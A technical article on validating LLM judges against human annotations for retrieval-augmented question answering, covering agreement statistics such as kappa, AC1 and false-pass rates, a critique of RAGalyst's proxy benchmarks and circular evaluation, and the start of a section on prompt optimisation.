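# Validating LLM judges against human annotations in domain-specific retrieval-augmented question answering

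## What an LLM judge scores and how its agreement with people is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions from a collection of documents. A search component finds passages related to the question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Organisations build RAG systems for clinical guidance, engineering manuals and regulations so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers based on the organisation's own documents.

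Specialists have little time to read thousands of answers, and developers want new scores after every change to the search settings or the prompt. Many teams therefore use a second language model, the LLM judge ("judge" for short), to score the answers, with a prompt that describes what to look for. To test whether the judge's scores are valid, people label a sample of the same answers and the team compares the two sets of labels. These people are called annotators, or expert annotators if they are qualified in the subject. The result depends heavily on which quality the judge scored and which statistic the team computed.

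### One question through the system

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, built as a package for the statistical language R. The software first cuts the documents into overlapping chunks, 1,600 characters long in the paper's experiments. It converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then embeds each question in the same way, picks the five nearest chunks and puts them into the prompt of the model that writes the answer. The search always returns five chunks, even when none of them is relevant, so any refusal to answer, called an abstention, has to come from the writing model.

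In an invented example, a bridge inspector asks how often to inspect the hanger cables. The current manual requires an inspection every 12 months, and the evaluators take this as the correct answer, called the reference answer. But the collection still holds a ten-year-old edition that requires one every 24 months. The search returns the old page, and the system answers "Every 24 months."

A judge of answer correctness receives the question, the system's answer and the reference answer. It decides how far the system's answer agrees in substance with the reference, and here it should reject the answer. A judge of faithfulness receives the answer and the retrieved passages, with no reference answer. It decides whether the passages support the answer's claims, even if those claims are false, and here the passages do support them. A judge of answerability needs only the question and the passages.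 It decides whether the passages contain enough to answer the question, and a page that gives an interval in plain words will normally pass.

So the inspector gets a faithful answer to an answerable question, and it is wrong. Other combinations arise just as easily:

| Retrieved page | System's answer | Correctness | Answerability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current edition, 12 months | 12 months | Correct | Yes | Faithful |
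| Old edition, 24 months | 24 months | Wrong | Yes | Faithful |
| Old edition, 24 months | 12 months, from the model's training | Correct | Yes | Unfaithful |
| A page about repainting | 12 months, from the model's training | Correct | No | Unfaithful |
| A page about repainting | Abstention | No match with the reference | No | No claims to check |

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 real cases like that of the outdated manual, in which official guidance, law, software documentation or platform policy was reversed. In the paper's stress test of GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that the model had got right without any document. An answer that repeats an outdated document is faithful to it, so a faithfulness judge cannot catch this failure. An answerability judge will also miss it unless its prompt includes a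 check that the passage is still in force.

The scoring scales differ between tools. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025), a framework for evaluating RAG on specialised documents, scores answerability as 0 or 1 and the other two qualities anywhere between 0 and 1. The correctness measure on the *Nvidia Metrics* page of Ragas, an open-source library of RAG measures, uses a judge that rates the answer 0, 2 or 4. The judge then rates again with the answer and the reference swapped, and the two ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, a 2026 study of question answering over long documents, a GPT-5 judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer of "unanswerable" gets full marks if the reference is also "unanswerable", and 0 if the reference contains a real answer.

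An LLM judge usually scores faithfulness in two steps. In the procedure on Ragas' *Faithfulness* page, the judge splits the answer into separate claims, then checks each one against the passages. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. If the passage gives Einstein's birth as 14 March 1879 in Germany, the answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" contains one supported and one unsupported claim, so it scores 0.5. An abstention makes no claims, so its score is undefined. Partly for this reason, Rehman and colleagues tested only questions that the documents could answer.

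### Why judges took over from word overlap

Older evaluations counted the words an answer shares with the reference. Exact match gives a point only when the two strings are identical. Token F1 combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count shared words and phrases.

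On the bridge question, the wrong answer "every 24 months" gets an F1 of 0.67 because it shares two of its three words with the reference "every 12 months", while the right answer "once a year" shares none and gets 0. Extra words also lower the score. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an F1 of 1.00 for "Sweden" and 0.40 for "The country is Sweden" when the reference answer is "Sweden". In the same paper, changing only the prompt that requested the answers raised one model's average F1 from 18.7% to 52.9%.

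In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,288 answers to reading-comprehension questions by hand and found that LLM judges' scores correlated with the labels more strongly than exact match or F1 did. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Exact match reached 0.22 and F1 reached 0.40, while the best of the three judges reached 0.85 and the weakest, a small 7-billion-parameter model, reached 0.65.

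Word overlap works for some purposes. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset whose answers are mostly names, BLEU and ROUGE correlated above 0.85 with human judgments when used to rank whole systems on text questions. LLM judges did better than these metrics on single answers, with correlations of around 0.6 to 0.8. In *ListQA* (2026), where graders marked 3,313 short list items, a judge agreed with the graders only somewhat better than a ROUGE cut-off did. Names and list items leave little room for paraphrase. Word overlap is a poor guide for answers about a dose or an inspection interval, where a single digit can change the meaning.

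### Ninety-one per cent agreement, and what it hides

Raw agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose annotators read 100 answers and call 90 correct. The judge passes 88 of those 90 and 7 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators say correct | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Annotators say wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

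The two agree on 88 + 3 = 91 answers, so raw agreement is 91%. That is above the median of 83% across 13 healthcare studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), where agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%. But a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with these annotators 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own label frequencies:

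kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators mark 90% of the answers correct, and the judge passes 95%. If the judge assigned its passes at random, both would approve 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the answers and both would reject 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so chance agreement is 0.86. Observed agreement is 0.91, which gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. The judge's agreement with the annotators is therefore roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect. A judge that passes every answer has a kappa of 0.

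Kappa gives a warning without saying which way the judge errs. Two error rates do that:

false-pass rate = wrong answers that the judge passes / all wrong answers

false-fail rate = correct answers that the judge rejects / all correct answers

Here the judge fails 2 of 90 correct answers, a false-fail rate of about 2%, and passes 7 of 10 wrong ones, a false-pass rate of 70%. Using it as a filter reduces the share of wrong answers among those that reach users only from 10% to 7.4% (7 of 95). The system's accuracy is also 95% according to the judge but 90% according to the annotators, although statistical methods exist for correcting such a score.

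The 70% is also imprecise because it rests on only ten answers. A standard 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 runs from about 40% to 89%. A good system gives few wrong answers, so a team that labels 100 randomly chosen answers learns a lot about false fails but very little about false passes, which are the errors that hurt people in a safety-critical field. The remedy is to find more wrong answers to label.

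Raw agreement and kappa also depend on the share of wrong answers. If half of the answers were wrong and the judge's two error rates stayed the same, raw agreement would drop from 91% to about 64%, and kappa from 0.36 to about 0.28. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to accuracy, F1 and kappa for this reason. They recommend calculating the share of correct verdicts within each class and averaging the two, which gives the example judge (0.98 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.64 regardless of the share of wrong answers.

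In one case from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 model responses violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. That seems right if a missed violation is serious, but balanced accuracy weights the two classes equally, and a hospital might weight them differently. Reporting both error rates lets readers apply their own weights.

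Collot and colleagues also argue that kappa is the wrong measure because it captures consistency between two raters, when the aim is accuracy against the truth. This argument works where the labels are the truth, but in specialist fields they are often the opinion of one or two busy people, in which case it makes sense to treat the annotator as a second fallible rater.

In practice, raw agreement is regularly higher than kappa. One study in the healthcare review had 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two responses. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively right labels, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels 66.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.283, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 95.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.875. The gaps were larger on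 MT-Bench, at 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, but they should be read with some caution because the raw agreement there leaves out the items that people called a tie.

### Near-perfect agreement with a kappa of zero

Kappa can also be low when annotators agree on almost every item. Rehman and colleagues had two annotators check whether the retrieved passages supported each statement in the reference answers. For the questions about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one annotator marked all 30 statements as supported and the other marked 29. They agreed on 96.7% of the statements, but kappa was 0.

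The first annotator marked all 30 items "supported" and the second marked 29, so chance agreement is 1 × 29/30, or 96.7%. Observed agreement is also 96.7%, which makes the numerator of kappa, and therefore kappa itself, zero. This does not mean the annotators were guessing, because kappa is zero whenever one rater uses a single label and the other uses both. If the second annotator had also marked all 30 "supported", kappa would have been 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

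Similarly, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked labels and agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.067 because almost everything they checked was correct.

Gwet's AC1 is a common response to the problem. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of "correct" verdicts averaged across both raters. This value shrinks as one label becomes dominant, whereas kappa's chance agreement grows. For the *Alice* statements, AC1 is 0.966, which fits the annotators' high rate of agreement.

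On the 100 answers, however, AC1 is about 0.90 for a judge that misses 70% of the errors, and a judge that passed every answer without reading it would get 0.89. AC1 avoids the low values that kappa can give despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. But it can again give a high score to a judge that always chooses the common label, which kappa was designed to prevent.

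Another result from the ragR study shows why it helps to have both. The annotators and the judge checked the faithfulness of 175 statements on a UNESCO policy brief. The judge agreed with the annotators on 93.1% of them on average, with an AC1 of 0.926 and a kappa of −0.010. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.615 with each other on the same statements, so the lopsided labels behind the *Alice* effect don't by themselves explain the judge's low kappa. The annotators flagged many of the same unsupported statements, and the judge seldom flagged those. Rehman and colleagues describe the judge's agreement as very strong, which is true by AC1. For a team that wants the judge to find unsupported claims, kappa is more useful, even if it rests on few statements.

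### Scores on a scale, and the harsh judge

Many judges give partial credit, for example by scoring answers 0, 0.5 or 1. Plain kappa counts a disagreement between 0.5 and 1 the same as one between 0 and 1. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, both in the observed agreement and in the agreement expected by chance. With linear weights on this scale, identical ratings count as full agreement, neighbouring ratings as half, and opposite ends as none. Quadratic weights raise the value for neighbouring ratings to three quarters. The two schemes can give quite different results on the same data, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the scheme is reported. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

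Pearson correlation measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation uses the ranks of the scores instead, so it measures only how similarly the raters order the items. Neither changes if one rater scores every item higher by the same amount.

Suppose that annotators give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 points out of 5, and the judge gives the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge is one point too harsh every time. Pearson correlation subtracts each rater's average before comparing scores, so this constant difference disappears and the correlation is 1. Spearman correlation is also 1 because both rank the answers in the same order. Raw agreement is 0 because the two never give the same score, plain kappa is about −0.23, and linearly weighted kappa is about 0.33. With a pass mark of 3, the annotators pass three answers and the judge passes two.

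Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judge's Verdict* that correlation alone cannot validate a judge. They imagine a judge that scores 0.3 points below the annotators on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

Whether the judge's harshness matters depends on how its scores are used. A developer choosing between two search settings only needs to know which is better, so a constant offset does no harm as long as the judge is equally harsh on both. Gao and colleagues validate their judges with Spearman correlation, which suits that use. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, the GPT-5 judge scored consistently higher than word-overlap F1 but ranked the conditions in the same order. A hospital that blocks every answer below a pass mark needs the scores themselves to be accurate, and a high correlation doesn't show that they are.

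### People as the yardstick

Human annotators don't reach a kappa of 1 with each other, because they read instructions differently and some answers are partly right. A judge shouldn't be expected to reach it either. Han and colleagues had three annotators mark each of 1,994 answers, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. A judge with a kappa of 0.78 against those same people disagrees with them about as much as they disagree among themselves, and a much higher kappa would need explaining.

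A judge's agreement with experts has to be compared with the experts' agreement with one another on the same items, since some questions are harder to agree on. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for every judge. One of its tasks was to compare two hospital discharge summaries. When the question was which summary was more clinically useful, the experts' agreement with one another (AC1) was only 0.496, and the best judge reached 0.418. When the question was which summary a human had written, the experts reached 0.931 and the best judge 0.814. The best judge's agreement was far better on the second question by the usual verbal labels, but it was 0.117 below the experts' own agreement, compared with 0.078 on the first.

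Agreement between the judge and people must also be measured the same way as agreement among people, and often it isn't. Ahmed and colleagues had two PhD students label 200 answers as up to date, superseded or unclear. The students agreed on 76.0% of them (kappa 0.621), and a third person settled the other 48. The judge matched 92.5% of the final labels. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first compares one student with another and the second compares the judge with a consensus whose disagreements had already been resolved. If the third person sided with one of the two students in every dispute, and the agreed labels stood, the students would average 88% agreement with the same consensus, and the judge's lead would shrink from 16.5 points to 4.5. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the judge's kappa with each annotator separately and averaging the results.

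Agreement between two LLM judges is no replacement for checking a judge against people. Ahmed and colleagues had a second judge, from a different model family, mark 840 medical answers, and the two judges reached a kappa of 0.93. That makes it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of one model, but two models can make the same mistakes. A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95, yet it had the worst position bias of the 21 judges. When shown each pair of responses in both orders, it favored one position, choosing it about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position about 50% of the time.

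Experts can agree on a wrong answer. Two engineers who trained on the old manual, for example, will both say that 24 months is correct. Where experts barely agree, matching their level of agreement is a low standard, and the labelling instructions probably need work before anyone tests a judge. Computing the error rates between people, as well as kappa, also helps. If one engineer would pass two of the ten answers that a colleague calls wrong, a judge that passes seven of them is doing worse than the engineer, even if it agrees with the colleague just as often overall.

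## RAGalyst: two judge metrics for military, cybersecurity and bridge engineering documents

A team without labelled answers from its own field can test its judge on a proxy benchmark, a dataset that people labelled for another task. Gao and colleagues at the University of Houston did this with RAGalyst, which they published in November 2025 and call "human-aligned". RAGalyst writes test questions from an organisation's documents, filters them with LLM judges, and has a judge grade a RAG system's answers to the remaining questions. Gao and colleagues applied it to documents on military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering, but the human labels behind its two new judge metrics are for news headlines, image captions and encyclopedia paragraphs.

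### From a manual to a graded answer

RAGalyst splits the documents into chunks of up to 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 tokens, and stores an embedding of each chunk. It then picks chunks at random. For each one, a language model acting as a user writes a question that the chunk can answer, and the software checks that the question is specific and unambiguous. A language model acting as a subject expert then writes the reference answer from the same chunk.

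Judges then score each pair for answerability, faithfulness and answer relevance (how directly the answer addresses the question). The software discards any pair that misses a threshold. These steps make it slow. On a single thread, it produces about 0.9 pairs a minute, compared with 14.6 for the question generator in Ragas.

In Gao and colleagues' example, the chunk comes from a US Army training circular and lists four events, including enemy contact, after which a reconnaissance team goes back to its release point. The generated question is what a team must do if it makes enemy contact, and the reference answer is that it must return to the release point.

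The RAG system under test receives only the question. It searches the whole collection and writes an answer, and the correctness judge compares that answer with the reference. Gao and colleagues generated 500 question-answer pairs for each field and tested nine models for writing the answers. The models' average correctness ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the questions and reference answers, filtered them and graded the results.

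The pipeline needs no human review, which is convenient but risky. In the earlier bridge inspector example, if the random chunk came from the ten-year-old manual, the pipeline would store "every 24 months" as the reference answer. The filters would probably accept that answer because the chunk supports it, and the correctness judge would then mark down any system that gave the current interval.

### The handwritten prompts

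The correctness prompt gives the judge a "student answer" and a "ground truth", without the question, and requests a score from 0 to 1. It describes five levels:

| Score | Description in the prompt, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Unrelated to the reference |
| 0.3 | Slightly relevant, but doesn't align with the reference |
| 0.5 | Moderately relevant, with inaccuracies |
| 0.7 | Aligns with the reference, with minor errors or omissions |
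| 1.0 | Completely accurate |

The scale combines relevance and accuracy in one score. The answer "Every 24 months" is on topic but inaccurate, so it could earn 0.5, even though an inspector who followed it would leave the cables unchecked for an extra year.

The answerability prompt gives the judge a passage and a question. The judge should return 1 only if the passage contains everything needed to answer the question without assumptions or outside knowledge. It should return 0 if anything important is missing or ambiguous, or if the reader would have to infer something beyond the text. This definition is strict, and other frameworks define answerability differently.

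### Sentence similarity as a stand-in for correctness

For the correctness judge, Gao and colleagues used the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), a set of 8,628 sentence pairs that Cer, Diab and colleagues presented in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017). The sentences come from news, image captions and online forums. Crowdworkers rated how close the sentences in each pair were in meaning, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent). Gao and colleagues drew 500 pairs at random, treated one sentence as the reference answer and the other as the system's answer, and rescaled the ratings to a range of 0 to 1.

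With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.874. Cosine similarity, a direct comparison of the two sentences' embeddings, reached 0.622. Ragas's correctness metric, also running on GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.836 according to the paper's results table but 0.843 according to its text. An automatically optimised version of the prompt later reached 0.894, and Gao and colleagues used it in the rest of their experiments.

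The paper gives a standard error of 0.053 for the correlation of 0.874. This error applies to the transformed correlation (Fisher's z), and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.90. The same calculation for Ragas's correlation of 0.836 gives 0.80 to 0.86. The lead over Ragas is small, but it is probably real if both metrics scored the same pairs.

Some of it may also come from the choice of benchmark. According to Ragas' *Answer Correctness* page, the metric breaks both texts into statements and computes an F1 score from the ones they share. "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879" has one statement in common with the reference "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany", adds a false one and misses a true one, so its F1 is 0.5. By default, Ragas gives this F1 a weight of 75% and embedding similarity the other 25%. An image caption often contains a single statement,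 so its F1 can only be 0 or 1 and the metric is unlikely to match a finely graded human rating. A long answer contains more statements, so its F1 can take more values.

The larger problem is that similar sentences can give opposite instructions. One STS-B pair describes a girl in water "without goggles or a swimming cap" and a girl in water with both. Human annotators rated the pair 3 out of 5, or 0.6 after rescaling. If the question were whether a maintenance crew has to wear goggles, an answer that contradicted the reference would deserve 0, but a judge that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would give it 0.6.

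Similarity ratings are also too low for correct answers that add harmless detail. An answer that contains everything in the reference plus a true detail is still correct, but it is less similar to the reference. Cer and colleagues illustrate a rating of 4, which becomes 0.8, with "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game." On this scale, a correct answer with an extra detail and a dangerous reversal can score only 0.2 apart.

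The 500 pairs also range from unrelated sentences to close paraphrases, and the two extremes are easy to tell apart. In the three specialist fields, most answers were on topic, so the judge had to distinguish correct answers from nearly correct ones. A correlation over the whole range is weak evidence of how well it can do that.

*RAG-Zeval* (2025), published six months before RAGalyst, used a closer proxy. It tested correctness judges on pairs of answers to the same question, with human labels on a five-step scale for which answer is more correct. Those labels don't come from bridge engineers either, but they do concern the correctness of answers.

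### Why correct answers lost marks

The penalty for extra detail seems to have lowered scores in all three fields. Gao and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify why GPT-4o-mini's answers to the 1,500 questions fell short of full correctness, allowing several reasons per answer. GPT-5 classed 71.3% of the answers as too specific. They explain that the reference answer is short because it comes from a single chunk, while the tested system receives ten chunks and writes more. Among answers that scored above 0.75, excess detail accounted for the vast majority of the lost marks.

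The Gemini models generally scored higher on correctness than the GPT models, which Gao and colleagues suspect write longer answers. A gap between average scores of 0.80 and 0.86 may therefore partly reflect answer length.

Errors that could hurt someone were much rarer. GPT-5 found fabricated facts in 6.1% of the answers and factual contradictions in 3.9%. Average correctness did not track them well:

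| Field | Average correctness of GPT-4o-mini | Answers with fabricated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Military operations | 0.80 | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.79 | 7.4% |
| Bridge engineering | 0.82 | 8.4% |

Bridge engineering has the highest average and also the most fabrication. The averages differ little, but a team that looked only at them would have no reason to worry more about bridge engineering documents than about military manuals.

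This depends on GPT-5's diagnoses being right. Gao and colleagues checked ten from each field by hand and found no errors. But if GPT-5 were wrong 9.5% of the time, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors one time in twenty (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05), so the check does not rule out an error rate of nearly 10%, or about 140 of the 1,500 answers. For a single field, with only ten diagnoses checked, it does not rule out an error rate of 26%. The check is weakest for fabricated facts, the most serious category, because a random sample of 30 would contain only about two such answers.

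The paper's authors checked diagnoses that GPT-5 had already made. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a catalogue of ways LLM-based evaluation goes wrong, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) describe the rubber-stamp effect, in which people trust a model's label and stop looking at it critically. Checkers can avoid this by writing down their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

### A correlation of 0.70 between yes and no

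Gao and colleagues tested the answerability judge on 500 items from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018). Each item has a paragraph, a question and a label for whether the paragraph answers the question. The Spearman correlation between judge and labels was 0.700 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.752 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine models. Gao and colleagues highlight the 0.752, but they chose GPT-4o-mini for the rest of the paper because of its speed and cost, so 0.700 is the relevant figure for their later results.

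Spearman correlation is an odd choice for yes/no labels. With only two labels, every "yes" shares one rank and every "no" shares another. The ranks then contain the same information as the labels, and the result equals the phi coefficient, the usual correlation for a two-by-two table. If the labels and the judge both call half of the questions answerable, phi is the share of matching verdicts minus the share of mismatches, which gives

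error rate = (1 − phi) / 2

A phi of 0.70 therefore means that the judge is wrong on about 15% of the questions, or 75 out of 500. Cohen's kappa is also 0.70 in this case. The table applies the formula to some of the tested models:

| Judge | Correlation on STS-B | Correlation on SQuAD 2.0 | Implied error rate on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.874 | 0.700 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.857 | 0.723 | 14% |
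| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.857 | 0.436 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.777 | 0.749 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.805 | 0.752 | 12% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked last of the nine models on sentence similarity but second on answerability. GPT-4.1-nano matched a larger model from the same family on similarity but made twice as many errors on answerability. If a good result on one proxy benchmark doesn't predict the result on another, it is hard to assume that either predicts performance on bridge inspection manuals.

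The 15% error rate depends on an even split between answerable and unanswerable questions, which holds for the development and test sets of SQuAD 2.0. Only a third of the questions in the training set are unanswerable, so for a sample from that set, a phi of 0.70 would mean an error rate of about 13%.

Like kappa, phi doesn't show whether a judge's errors are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. With phi at 0.70, the judge accepts 15% of the unanswerable questions if it errs equally often both ways, 34% if all its errors are wrong acceptances, and none if all are wrong rejections. The paper doesn't report this acceptance rate, which matters most for a filter meant to keep bad questions out of a test set.

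Some of the errors are mistakes in the labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labeled "unanswerable" and found that the paragraph did answer 7 of them. At that error rate, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.93.

Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 so that the paragraph lacked the answer but contained something that looked like one. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Of the 100 questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected, 21 swapped a name, number or date and 20 relied on an antonym.

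Users of a real system often ask unanswerable questions because the document lacks information they expected to find. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 questions that a company's privacy policy left unanswered. Of the relevant, clearly worded ones, 95.7% asked for something that a reader could reasonably expect in a privacy policy but that this one didn't contain. A judge may find such questions easier to spot than SQuAD's deliberately misleading ones, so the 15% could be too high an estimate for practical use as well as too low.

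The judge's training data may also have included the test data. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) warn in *RepLiQA* that public benchmarks can leak into language models' training data and inflate the models' scores. STS-B and SQuAD 2.0 had been public for at least seven years when Gao and colleagues used them. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o-mini memorised the labels, but any memorisation would not help it on an organisation's private documents.

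### Datasets that the same judge filtered and scored

Gao and colleagues used the answerability judge a second time, to measure the quality of the finished datasets. They compared RAGalyst's questions with questions that Ragas generated from the same documents and, for two public collections, with questions that people wrote. The figures are the share of questions that the judge called answerable:

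| Documents | Written by people | RAGalyst | Ragas |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA (scientific articles) | 0.620 | 0.994 | 0.418 |
| RepLiQA (invented documents) | 0.740 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
| Military operations | – | 0.994 | 0.618 |
| Cybersecurity | – | 0.974 | 0.306 |
| Bridge engineering | – | 0.990 | 0.473 |

RAGalyst's scores could hardly have been low, because its pipeline keeps only the questions that a judge accepts, and the same judge will accept nearly all of them again, however often it is wrong. This weakens Gao and colleagues' conclusion that their datasets outperform both the handmade ones and those from Ragas. The 13 of 500 cybersecurity questions that fell short presumably did so because the judge's verdicts changed between runs. The comparison on faithfulness and answer relevance has the same flaw, because the pipeline filters on those too.

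Dietz and colleagues call this circularity, and they measured how large the effect can be in search. They used an LLM judge called Umbrela to reorder the results of systems from the 2024 RAG track of TREC, an annual evaluation campaign for search technology. When Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, but they scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with labels from human assessors. The reordering did improve the results according to the human labels, so RAGalyst's filter may well improve its questions, but the filter's own judge can't be used to measure the improvement.

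The scores of the human-written questions provide more evidence about the judge. For *COVID-QA* (Möller, Reina and colleagues, 2020), 15 volunteers with at least a master's degree in biomedical sciences marked answers in scientific articles and wrote questions to fit them. A medical doctor then checked all 2,019 pairs. Every question should therefore have an answer in its article, yet the judge rejected 38% of them. If the experts are right, this error rate is far higher than the judge's 15% on SQuAD 2.0. Even if all its errors on SQuAD 2.0 were wrong rejections, it would have rejected 34% of the answerable questions there, slightly less than in *COVID-QA*.

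Some of the rejections may be fair. A question that is clear to someone with the article open can be vague on its own, and the judge was instructed to reject ambiguous questions. The articles also average about 6,100 tokens, so if the judge was given only an excerpt, the answer may have been elsewhere in the article. A biomedical expert could check by reading a few dozen of the rejected questions. Gao and colleagues do not report such a check, and they treat the low score as evidence of a problem with the dataset.

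RepLiQA's score of 0.740 has a simpler explanation. Monteiro and colleagues gave the question writers only a summary of each document so that some questions would have no answer in the full text, and about 20% have none. If Gao and colleagues kept these in, a perfect judge would have given the dataset about 0.79, so 0.740 suggests that the judge works fairly well. The RepLiQA annotators were students and graduates working for a data-annotation company, though Gao and colleagues also describe them as human experts.

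The human answers in COVID-QA scored 0.399 on answer relevance, against 0.947 for RAGalyst's. The metric comes from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023). A language model generates possible questions from the answer alone, and the score is their similarity to the real question. Answers that repeat the question therefore tend to score higher. RAGalyst's answer about the reconnaissance team, for example, mentions the enemy contact again before giving the instruction. The human answers in COVID-QA are short passages marked by experts, which give the model much less to work from. A short answer such as "every 12 months" can score low even when it tells an inspector everything the question asked for.

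Gao and colleagues tested whether a model does better on questions it wrote itself. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B each generated 500 military questions and answered all three sets. Only Qwen3-30B got its highest correctness score on its own questions, which is reassuring about the choice of question writer. But GPT-4o-mini was always the judge, so the test can't show whether a different judge would have ranked the models differently.

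### The case for borrowed labels

Gao and colleagues used proxies because many classified or sensitive fields have no labelled question sets. Confidentiality rules limit who may read the documents, the formats are inconsistent, and labelling is expensive. The DEVCOM Analysis Center, a US Army organisation, sponsored the work.

They also argue that developers have rarely compared LLM-based RAG metrics with human judgment. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) supports them, finding no compelling evidence that the Ragas metrics are valid. Es and colleagues had provided some evidence, however, by having two annotators compare pairs of answers or passages for questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Ragas scores matched the annotators' choices in 95% of cases for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance, which measures how little unneeded material the retrieved text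 contains. That test did not cover answer correctness, so the STS-B comparison did fill a gap.

Proxy benchmarks help rule out unsuitable judges. GPT-4.1-nano apparently got 28% of SQuAD's answerability labels wrong, which makes it a poor candidate for filtering questions in any field. These benchmarks are much weaker evidence that a judge is good enough for a particular field, and no annotator from any of the three fields labelled answers or questions to test these two metrics.

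Cost is a strong reason not to write and label 1,500 questions by hand, but validating a judge takes far fewer labels. At two minutes per answer, a bridge engineer could label 100 answers in under three and a half hours. Confidentiality is no obstacle if the engineer already works with the documents. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026), a study from the telecoms company Orange, recommends this kind of check on the system under development, because otherwise a team can't know that a metric will compare versions of that system reliably.

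Local checks can reveal problems that a good overall figure hides. Rehman and colleagues found that their judge matched the annotators' answer-relevance ratings exactly for 80% to 90% of answers. In one of their three experiments, though, the judge marked down different answers from the few that the annotators did. For RAGalyst, a sample of 100 would be most useful if it included reversed instructions, wrong intervals and correct answers with extra detail, because similarity is a poor guide to correctness in those cases.

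## Optimising the judge's prompt against human labels

A judge's verdicts depend on how its prompt is worded, and a team can use labelled answers to compare wordings. Prompt optimisation software automates this by generating new versions of the prompt, running the judge on labelled items and keeping the version that agrees best with the labels. Gao and colleagues tried this on RAGalyst's two judge metrics, using three optimisers from DSPy, an open-source framework for building and tuning prompts. The correctness judge improved slightly, but the answerability judge got worse.

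Testing an optimised prompt fairly requires three separate sets of human labels. The optimiser learns from a training set and chooses between candidate prompts on a validation set. The team then scores the chosen prompt once on a held-out set. The validation score will be too high, because the chosen prompt scored highest partly by chance on those items.

### How four optimisers work

Suppose a bridge engineer has labelled 100 answers, and the judge keeps passing answers that give the wrong inspection interval.

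LabeledFewShot draws k labelled items at random and pastes them into the prompt with their labels. It doesn't change the instructions or try to maximise a score. The judge gets an example of a wrong interval that the engineer marked 0 only if the draw happens to include one.

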